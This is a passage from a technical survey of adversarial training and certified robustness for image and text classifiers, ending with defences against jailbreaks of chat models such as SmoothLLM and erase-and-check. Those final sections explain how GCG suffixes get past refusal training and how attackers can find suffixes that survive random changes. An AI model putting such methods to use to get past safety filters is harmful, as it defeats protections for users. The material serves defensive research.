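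Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the quantisation step. VQGAN redraws the picture after the attack, so the network never trains on the fine pixel pattern that a gradient attack produces. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that DAT is a way to improve accuracy on clean and unfamiliar pictures. There is little evidence that it can serve as a defence.

### Gains without discrete images

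Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) raised clean accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary PGD perturbations of pixels in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, three years before DAT. They believed that earlier attempts had failed because adversarial and clean images come from different distributions, and they traced part of the harm to batch normalisation. This layer rescales a network's internal features using their mean and variance within the current batch, and when half the batch is adversarial, those statistics match neither the clean images nor the adversarial ones.

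Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a main and an auxiliary set of normalisation layers and shares all the other layers. In each training step, it uses the auxiliary set to generate adversarial pictures from the clean batch, then runs the clean pictures through the main set and the adversarial ones through the auxiliary set. It adds the two losses and updates the network once. Developers drop the auxiliary set after training.

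| Network | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Here plain adversarial training also mixes clean and adversarial pictures, but with a single set of normalisation layers. On the two ResNets, the separate layers turn a loss in accuracy into a gain. On EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, they add only 0.1 points to clean accuracy, though they help more on corrupted pictures. AdvProp also takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training, by Mao and colleagues' count. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's accuracy falls severely when developers shorten its training to use only the ordinary amount of computation.

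AdvProp depends on batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers lack. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, it beat DAT on ResNet-50, with 77.6% clean accuracy against 76.5%, but fell slightly below ordinary training on ViT-B/16. Pyramid AT, another pixel method, reached 81.7% on ViT-B/16, slightly above DAT's 81.5%. Unlike DAT, AdvProp and Pyramid AT do not convert images into discrete codes.

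Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, provide a closer comparison between the two kinds of input. Their method, VILLA, trains models that read a text and a picture together. These models receive the picture as a list of feature vectors, one for each region an object detector has found. VILLA perturbs either these features or the word embeddings, never both at once, and adds up the losses from the two cases. It accumulates gradients over several steps, as FreeLB does. It also uses the KL divergence to penalize changes that a perturbation causes in the model's output probabilities.

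VILLA raised the accuracy of UNITER-large, then the leading model of this kind, from 74.02% to 74.87% on questions about pictures. On a harder test, where the model must also choose the right justification for its answer, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.7%. Gan and colleagues then perturbed only one kind of input in the smaller UNITER-base:

| Perturbed input | Questions about pictures | Answer and justification |
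|---|---|---|
| None | 72.70% | 57.31% |
| Word embeddings | 73.50% | 59.67% |
| Image features | 73.50% | 59.68% |
| Each in turn | 73.59% | 59.75% |

Perturbing only the image features produced nearly the whole gain, almost exactly as much as perturbing only the word embeddings. If the gain depended on language being discrete, perturbing the word embeddings should have helped more. With another model, VILLA lowered accuracy on the training data but raised it on new data, as one would expect if it reduces overfitting. However, the image features come from a detector that has already discarded most pixel detail, so the experiment does not show that perturbing raw pixels would work equally well.

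### Discreteness or closeness to clean data

AdvProp, Pyramid AT and VILLA show that clean accuracy can rise without discrete perturbations. Mao and colleagues offered a second explanation for DAT, taken from the work on AdvProp, which is that its altered pictures stay close to the distribution of clean ones. They found that the correlation between the batch statistics of DAT's pictures and clean pictures inside a ResNet-50 was most often about 0.95, higher than for ordinary adversarial pictures. The FID, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, was 14.65 for DAT and 65.18 for pixel attacks. But a weaker pixel attack would also stay closer to the clean pictures, so a fair comparison needs attacks that raise the loss equally.

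Better evidence comes from a test in which they swapped VQGAN for other systems that also turn pictures into codes. They trained a ResNet-50 with each:

| System | Codebook entries | FID of its reconstructions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN, fine grid | 16,384 | 1.14 | 76.52% |
| VQGAN, fine grid | 256 | 1.49 | 76.52% |
| VQGAN, coarse grid, trained on ImageNet | 16,384 | 4.98 | 75.88% |
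| VQGAN, coarse grid, trained on other photographs | 16,384 | 5.15 | 75.65% |
| DALL-E's encoder | 8,192 | 32.01 | 75.23% |

All five are discrete, but the last three leave the network's clean accuracy below the 76.13% of ordinary training. Clean accuracy rises and falls with the quality of the reconstructions, and cutting the codebook from 16,384 entries to 256 does not change it. Larger perturbations also lower clean accuracy, which drops to 74.28% at α = 0.4, where 13% of the codes change.

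Closeness explains why DAT avoids the usual loss of accuracy, but it can't be enough to produce a gain, since a perturbation of zero is the closest of all and gives the network nothing new to learn. Mao and colleagues list a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with L2 perturbations of only 0.01, and its clean accuracy was 75.68%. In the AdvProp experiments, the smallest EfficientNet did best with pixel changes of at most 1/255, but the largest did slightly better with 4/255 and better still with 6/255. A large network can apparently learn from pictures further from the clean ones. The type of network matters too, because plain adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 helped EfficientNet-B7 and hurt every ResNet.

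Much of DAT's benefit also came from VQGAN, without any adversarial search. Training ResNet-50 on plain reconstructions raised its FGSM accuracy from 12.19% to 23.94%. Replacing 3.8% of the codes at random raised it to 29.01%, and choosing the replacements adversarially added only another 1.65 points. The search mattered more on DamageNet, where it accounted for 3.7 of the 8.5 points gained. Mao and colleagues did not include the obvious control, an encoder and decoder without the quantisation step, which would separate the effect of redrawing a picture from the effect of using discrete codes.

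Staying close to the clean data may even reduce accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Zhou and colleagues argue that training pictures should resemble those the model will be used on later, which can be far from ordinary photographs. Their method attacks CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions from the web, and trains a smaller network to match CLIP's outputs on the resulting pictures. A ViT-B trained with plain VQGAN reconstructions instead of the attacked pictures scored 80.9% on clean photographs and 49.3% on cartoons, graphics and other artistic renditions. Using the attacked pictures lowered the first score to 79.6% but raised the second to 65.1%. That gain depended on having CLIP as the teacher, and CLIP had probably been trained on a great deal of artwork.

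## Interval bounds for word substitutions

Even PGD can miss adversarial examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in which an attacker could change each pixel value in an image of a handwritten eight by up to 0.1. PGD took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points and never made the network misclassify the image, but an exhaustive search found a change that made the network classify it as a two.

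Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration from a stated set can change the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers for certified accuracy with interval bound propagation (IBP), and in 2019 two groups adapted the method to text.

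### Interval bounds for images

Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker's limit ε gives each pixel value its own interval. IBP works through the network layer by layer and computes an interval for each output from the intervals of the inputs. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If μ holds the centres of the input intervals and r their half-widths, the output intervals have

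μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The next step is usually ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. It never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. For example, an interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

The last layer gives a score for each label. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network predicts the correct label for every point in the box. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

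The intervals always contain every possible value, but they are often much wider than necessary because the method treats values as independent even when they are not. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the interval from itself gives −1 to 1. In an ordinary network, this excess width can build up until the final intervals are too wide to prove anything.

Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the intervals narrow. They formed a worst-case set of scores ẑ from the lower bound for the correct label y and the upper bounds for all the others, and minimised

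L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here z holds the ordinary scores, ℓ is the usual loss, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. Training began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε to its full size. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%, measured with a slower, more exact method. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places interval bounds at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

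### A box around the allowed substitutes

The threat model for images already specifies an interval for each pixel value, but the one for text gives a list of words, which Jia and colleagues had to turn into intervals. They let an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight near neighbours in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. For each coordinate of the embedding, they took the smallest and largest values among the original word and its substitutes. These intervals form the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all those words. Each position in the text has its own box, so a single calculation covers every combination of substitutions, even the 10³¹ or so in a typical IMDB review.

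Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the words allowed at one position have the vectors (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.8 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. If the next layer adds the two coordinates, the three words give 1.2, 1.3 and 1.0, so the true minimum is 1.0. The certified minimum is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which comes from a corner of the box where there is no word. If the model labels a review positive when the score is above 0.95, all three words give a positive label, but the certified minimum is too low to prove it.

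To reduce this slack, Jia and colleagues placed a trainable layer between the pre-trained embeddings and the rest of the network, and drew the box around its outputs. In the example, this layer could learn to produce the sum of the two numbers as one of its outputs. The box would then run from exactly 1.0 to 1.3 in that coordinate, whereas drawing the box first and adding afterwards would give 0.9 to 1.5. When they left the layer out, or drew the box before it, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB, hardly better than guessing between two labels.

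Text models also needed rules for operations that the image networks had not used. LSTMs and attention layers multiply pairs of values that both vary. The extremes of such a product always come from the ends of the two intervals, so it is enough to check four products. If one value lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the product lies between −4 and 8. Attention also uses the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word c is largest when its own score is at its upper bound u and all the other scores are at their lower bounds l:

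maximum weight = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(l_j)), summing over all j ≠ c

If the scores of two words can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each word's weight gets an upper bound of 0.73, although the weights can't both reach it.

Jia and colleagues also considered a much simpler defence, giving interchangeable words the same embedding. But linking each word to its substitutes, and those words to their own substitutes, put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

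### Accuracy with certified training

Jia and colleagues tested their method on IMDB reviews and on the inference task SNLI. They estimated an upper bound on robust accuracy with a genetic algorithm that combined and altered 60 candidate texts over 40 rounds. The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB and, on SNLI, for a simpler model that adds up the word vectors of each sentence.

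| Task | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Normal | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB | Data augmentation | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB | Certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Normal | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Data augmentation | – | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI | Certified | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Data augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each training text. On IMDB, the augmented model's true robust accuracy lies between 0.3% and 35.2%, and the certified model's lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Augmentation did much better on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence. In a long review, random copies cover few of the possible combinations of substitutions. Successful attacks on the certified IMDB model usually needed to change only a couple of words. Certified training had almost eliminated errors that depended on changing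 many words at once.

The certificates are also quick to compute. Checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack. However, each round of training took two to four times as long as normal.

Clean accuracy fell by 8 points on IMDB and 4 on SNLI, whereas language researchers who perturbed word embeddings had mostly seen it rise. Robustness and accuracy therefore trade off in text too when the robustness requirement is strong enough. The certified IMDB network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the normal network achieved on test reviews. Making the certified network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggested that tighter bounds or better optimisation might.

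### A limited number of substitutions

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, considered an attacker who can make up to δ changes anywhere in a text, each replacing a word with a synonym or a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Boxes are larger than necessary here because they also contain texts in which every symbol has changed.

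Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape. Let x be the vector for the whole original text and pₘ the vector for a text with one substitution. They moved each pₘ away from x by a factor of δ:

zₘ = x + δ(pₘ − x)

The shape consists of x, all the points zₘ and everything between them. A text with δ substitutions is the average of δ of these points, so it lies inside the shape. The researchers ran every point through the first layer, took the smallest and largest value of each output, and used ordinary interval bounds for the remaining layers.

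Their texts were short enough to check by trying every allowed change, up to about 1.4 million for one sentence. On film-review sentences with up to three typos, they compared this exact figure with accuracy under the HotFlip attack:

| Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | Under every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
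| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

On typos, the adversarially trained model looked slightly better than the certified one until the researchers tested every allowed change and found that the certified model did better. The gap was much smaller for synonyms, probably because no sentence had more than 5,136 altered versions. Under every allowed synonym substitution, adversarial training kept 74.6% accuracy and certified training kept 76.5%.

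### Limits of the substitution list

A certificate covers only the substitutions that the defender has listed. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word, whereas TextFooler considers up to 50, so an attacker can choose words that the proof doesn't cover. The defender can list more words, but each distant one enlarges the box and makes the proof harder.

The certificate also depends on every listed word preserving the correct label. One of Huang and colleagues' synonym swaps changed "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution", which is odd English but still negative. But a listed word could also reverse the opinion in a review, and the certificate would then guarantee that the model gives the wrong answer.

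### Transformers and the effect of depth

Both 2019 papers used small networks with few layers, and Huang and colleagues warned that the bounds would probably loosen with more layers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured how quickly the bounds loosen in the architecture behind BERT. They replaced fixed intervals with linear bounds, which keep each internal value between two linear functions of the input. Linear bounds preserve some of the connections between values that interval bounds lose, so x − x comes out as 0.

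Instead of a list of substitutes, they used a norm ball around the embedding of one word and looked for the largest radius at which they could prove that the answer stayed the same. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changed the answer. These are their average L-infinity distances on Yelp reviews:

| Layers | Certified by interval bounds | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
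|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

Each extra layer cut the interval radius by a factor of at least 300. Linear bounds did far better, but with three layers they covered only 3% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, whose standard version has 12 layers, because they considered it too challenging to verify tightly. They had not trained their transformers to keep interval bounds narrow, so interval bounds would do better than the table shows after training like Jia and colleagues'.

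Multiplication inside attention layers causes much of the remaining slack. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound that Shi and colleagues use for their product is q. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the true product is 0.09 and the bound is 0.9. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, add a second upper bound, k, which gives 0.1 at that point. The smaller of the two is always at least as good as q alone, but it isn't linear, and carrying both through the network would take exponentially more time. They therefore express the choice with ReLU, for which researchers already have good linear approximations. They tested the method on 1,400 verification tasks across ten models, including a compressed BERT called TinyBERT. It was more precise than Shi and colleagues' method on most tasks but took longer.

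Other recent work handles larger networks by proving more limited guarantees. *BernBRS* (2026) lets one word in each sentence vary by changing each of the 312 numbers that represent it by up to one standard deviation. It certifies the answer for 6,320 of 6,321 words, but the proof covers a student network that stands in for TinyBERT.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters, mainly facts about attention such as which word receives the most weight. The perturbations are only 3% to 7% as large as the nearest swap of one token for another, so the certificates do not cover real word substitutions. Beyond the first layer, the certificates are also weaker than a strict proof because they rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, multiplied by a safety factor. On the larger model,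 the method certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per input, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

Interval bounds assume that the input has a fixed length, so they don't directly cover an added or missing letter. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, dealt with such edits using Lipschitz constants, which image researchers were already using for certification. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Let g(S) be the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds another label's for the text S. If one edit can never change g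 by more than G, the correct label stays ahead for at least

k = ⌊g(S) / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a lead of 2.6 and G = 1, the certificate covers two edits. The smallest such number over all the other labels is the certified radius.

The researchers found G by multiplying the layers' limits. Levenshtein distance applies only to strings of symbols, so inside the network they used an existing extension of it to sequences of vectors, in which deleting a vector adds its length to the distance. During training they scaled every layer to keep its limit at 1.

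On AG News, the best model for the Lipschitz method had 74.80% clean accuracy. The method certified 38.80% of the news items against one edit and 13.93% against two. Trying every single edit showed a true robust accuracy of 62.07%, so the method failed to certify more than a third of the items that were robust to one edit. But the exhaustive check took about 29 seconds per item, compared with a hundredth of a second for the certificate. An adapted form of interval bounds certified 29.10% against one edit. On film-review sentences and IMDB, interval bounds certified more than the Lipschitz method, but they were as slow as the exhaustive check and could not handle two edits.

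Clean accuracy falls much more than in Jia and colleagues' experiments. On film-review sentences, a normally trained network scored 87.2% and the constrained one 66.6%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. These networks had a single convolutional layer, which held 150,000 weights in the AG News model. Transformers are harder to certify, because their tokenizers merge characters before the text reaches the network and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial mostly about images, describes the work as a first step in bringing these certificates to text.

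Certificates based on random sampling do not need layer-by-layer bounds, so they can cover much larger models, but they hold only with high probability. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions to certify against edits that change a text's length, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies sampling to large language models.

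## Randomized smoothing from image noise to altered text

Interval bounds become too loose for deep networks because they have to be calculated through every layer. The proof behind randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of an input, so the method works for a network of any size. Vision researchers developed it with pixel noise, and language researchers had to find something else to randomize.

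### Gaussian noise and the certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an image x, they make many copies, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and run f on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label:

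g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of x of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If there are two labels, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, then p_B = 0.1 and R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

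The proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of the image before and after an attack. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. Among classifiers with the same p_A, one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ has the largest drop in the probability of giving the original label. That probability falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which in the example stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ reaches 0.64. Since f might be that worst classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same procedure.

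No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate depends on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. This procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although g abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, g abstained on 1%.

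The classifier f also has to learn from noisy pictures, which lowers its clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% on ImageNet. These are the results for smoothed ones, with the best σ for each radius:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. But the attacker in RobustBench's ImageNet test may change every value by 4/255, which on a 224-by-224-pixel picture can produce an L2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

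### Random synonyms

Adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense, so *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random instead. Each word has a set of up to 100 related words, found by following chains of synonyms and keeping the nearest. The defender makes many copies of a text, replaces every word in each copy with a random member of its set, classifies the copies, and takes the most common label.

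Overlap again provides the proof. If an attacker changes "best" to "better", the random replacement comes from the set for "better". If the two sets share 99 of their 100 words, the swap affects the classifier's input in at most 1% of the copies. For a whole text, Ye and colleagues multiply the overlaps of all the words that the attacker may change, assuming the least favourable synonym for each:

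q = 1 − (overlap of word 1 × overlap of word 2 × …)

Each label's probability can change by at most q, so the answer cannot change if the top label leads by more than 2q. Suppose 20 words in a review have overlaps of 99% and all the others overlap completely. Then q = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, and a lead of more than 0.36 guarantees that the answer stays the same.

SAFER's guarantee covers any number of word swaps at once, as long as they all come from the defender's synonym table. On IMDB, it gave BERT a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Interval bounds could not handle BERT. With a small convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of the reviews, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' interval bounds.

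Larger sets of related words make the overlaps bigger but damage the text. With 20 words per set, the convolutional network had 88.47% clean accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy. With 100 words, clean accuracy was almost the same, at 88.09%. With 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell to 67.54% and certified accuracy fell to 65.13%.

### Random masking

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, objected that a defender never knows which synonyms an attacker will use. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random share of the words and takes a vote over the model's predictions on many masked copies. BERT and its successor RoBERTa suit this method because they were trained to fill in hidden words. The idea came from an image defence by Levine and Feizi (2020) that drops most of the pixels.

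Suppose a text has h words, of which k stay visible, and an attacker changes d of them. The chance that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When every changed word is hidden, the original and the altered text look identical to the classifier. The probability p of the original label can therefore fall by at most Δ. Masking 90% of the 44 words in an average AG News item leaves four. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is 0.39, so the original label keeps its majority if p was above 0.89.

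Zeng and colleagues tighten this by multiplying Δ by β, the probability that the classifier gives the original label to the unaltered text when at least one of the attacked positions is visible. They prove that step too, but β depends on which words the attacker picks, and they replace it with p, which lowers the requirement in the example from 0.89 to 0.83. To justify the replacement, they compared the two values for randomly chosen positions and found them almost equal. But a real attacker would choose the most informative words, and the classifier is probably right more often than usual when it can see them, so β could be larger than p. The published certificates are therefore approximations, whereas setting β to 1 would give a proof subject only to sampling error.

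Zeng and colleagues certified each text with 95% confidence, using 5,000 masked copies. The last column gives the largest number of changed words for which they could certify at least half of the texts. SST2 is a set of film-review sentences.

| Data | Words masked | Clean accuracy | Changed words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
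| SST2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| SST2 | 90% | 49.6% | none |

A news item contains many clues to its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word, which heavy masking usually hides.

The guarantee covers any replacement of the d words, including typos and synonyms, but not added or deleted words. It therefore covers changing "good" to "bad", even though that should change the answer in a sentiment task.

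RanMASK's accuracy under attack depended heavily on how it combined the predictions for the copies. On AG News, its accuracy against TextFooler was 55.1% with voting and 42.7% with averaged scores, compared with 15.8% for undefended RoBERTa. On SST2, averaging gave 8.9%, barely above the undefended model's 5.4%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that voting can mislead attacks that rely on a model's confidence scores, as happened when Li and colleagues tested SAFER.

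*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found a further sign of this problem in its own random-masking baseline, which resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. If masking removed the effect of the attack, more copies should have helped. The paper concludes that most of the baseline's robustness came from confusing the attack's search. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), RanMASK lost more clean accuracy than the other defences tested. Researchers still use the approach, and *RobustMask* (2025) extends it to models that rank documents.

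### Gaussian noise inside a text model

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, went back to Gaussian noise but added it inside the model. A small encoder s first turns the text into a vector. Interval bounds give the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ that each coordinate can take under the allowed word substitutions, so the vector can move by at most

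R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)² )

The defender adds noise to the vector many times, and a deeper network that includes BERT classifies each noisy version. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a radius R for the vote among these classifications, and the certificate holds if R̂ is no larger than R. For example, if two coordinates can move by 0.3 and 0.4 and the others cannot move, R̂ is 0.5, which is within the radius of 0.64 calculated earlier. Training penalises the model when R̂ comes too close to R. The interval bounds stay fairly tight because they pass through only a few layers, and randomized smoothing covers the deeper network.

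Zhao and colleagues call the method causal intervention by semantic smoothing (CISS). They argue that ordinary classifiers learn accidental links, such as one between professional jargon and negative reviews, and that the noise removes the influence of such features. The proof doesn't depend on this argument.

The guarantee covers any number of substitutions from Jia and colleagues' word lists. Each certificate took about 30,000 noisy samples and holds with 99.9% confidence. These are the certified accuracies when all three methods used the same lists:

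| Method | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional network | 68.60% | 83.81% |
| SAFER, BERT | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| CISS, BERT | 76.45% | 90.58% |

Under an actual substitution attack, CISS kept an accuracy of 78.29% on IMDB and 91.72% on Yelp, so its accuracy on unaltered text must be at least that high. Ordinary BERT scores more than 92% on unaltered IMDB text, so CISS could be up to about 14 points less accurate there.

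SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB is 18 points lower here than in its own paper. This seems to be mainly because the word lists differ. Zhao and colleagues describe Jia and colleagues' word lists as more complicated, and say that SAFER's chains of synonyms link unrelated words, as Jia and colleagues' chains did. The figure for interval bounds on IMDB also varies, from 68.60% here to 74.2% in Jia and colleagues' paper and 79.74% in Ye and colleagues'. Certified accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the attacker can make the same substitutions.

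### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. An attack called GCG searches for a suffix, usually gibberish, that turns a harmful request into a jailbreak. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%.

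SmoothLLM turns this into a defence:

1. Make N copies of the whole prompt and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Run the chat model on every copy and use a separate test to judge whether each response is harmful.
3. Return a response that agrees with the majority of those judgements.

The method needs no retraining, but each prompt requires N runs of the chat model. If a single altered copy has a probability α of producing a harmless response, the defence succeeds with probability

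Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summing over all t from N/2 to N

With ten copies and α = 0.8, this probability is 99.4%. With α = 0.4, it is only 37%, slightly worse than with one copy, because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely.

This sum is ordinary probability theory, and Robey and colleagues prove it. To calculate α, however, they assume that every suffix is "k-unstable", which means that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works if fewer do. In the image method, a defender can estimate p_A from the picture that needs a certificate. But k depends on the attacker's suffix, and an attacker can look for a suffix that survives random changes. Robey and colleagues support the assumption with an average over GCG suffixes on two models. The assumption also fits poorly with jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which have no fragile string.

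In the original tests, SmoothLLM lowered the success rates of four attacks, two of them to nearly zero. One of the four, PAIR, uses another language model to write its prompts. SmoothLLM also withstood versions of GCG that Robey and colleagues adapted to attack it. It modestly reduced performance on four ordinary language benchmarks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) later replaced the random characters with rewrites that preserve the meaning, and reported a better balance between safety and usefulness.

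*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences with a stronger attack that had full access to each defended system. Defences without randomness almost always failed. Models protected by SmoothLLM still refused about two-thirds of the harmful requests, but Chen and colleagues expect the true figure to be much lower, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request appears to ask for. They think the randomness mostly prevents the attack from finding suffixes that would work. Image defences with obfuscated gradients had misled attackers in much the same way.

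### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check in 2023. In its simplest form, it deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version, including the full one. The method requires neither random sampling nor assumptions about the attacker's suffix.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request on its own, and an attacker adds 20 tokens to the end. Deleting those 20 tokens restores the original request, which the filter flags whatever the tokens were. The proof therefore covers every suffix no longer than the maximum number of deletions. It still depends on the filter flagging the original request. Each extra deletion also requires another run of the filter, which adds another chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. Robey and colleagues object that filtering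 parts of a prompt takes more computation as the prompt gets longer.

Chen and colleagues describe a form of smoothing in which a defender leaves the beginning of a prompt intact and completely randomises everything after it. The certificate then covers either no suffix or a suffix of any length. They warn that unlimited coverage can mislead, because the detector will still flag a harmful request even when a few added words have made it harmless.

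### How small the proved guarantees are

Chen and colleagues also calculated what randomized smoothing can prove for current language models without assuming that suffixes are fragile. They certified safety detectors, which are language models instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful, because certifying a chat model's own responses remains difficult in practice. A detector scores each randomly altered copy from 0 to 1, and g(x) is the average score. If the defender masks each token with probability m and the attacker changes d tokens to produce x′, then

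g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − mᵈ)

The reasoning is the same as for RanMASK. The original and attacked prompts look identical only in copies where all d changed tokens are masked, which make up a share mᵈ of all copies. With m = 0.1 and two changed tokens, the guaranteed score of the attacked prompt is at most 0.01, even if the detector gives every copy of the original a score of 1.

A certificate is therefore possible only if the detector raises an alarm at very low average scores. Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on harmless prompts and set it at 0.000046. With m = 0.1, five changed tokens would reduce the guaranteed score to at most 0.00001, which is below the threshold, so even a perfect detector could not be certified against five changes.

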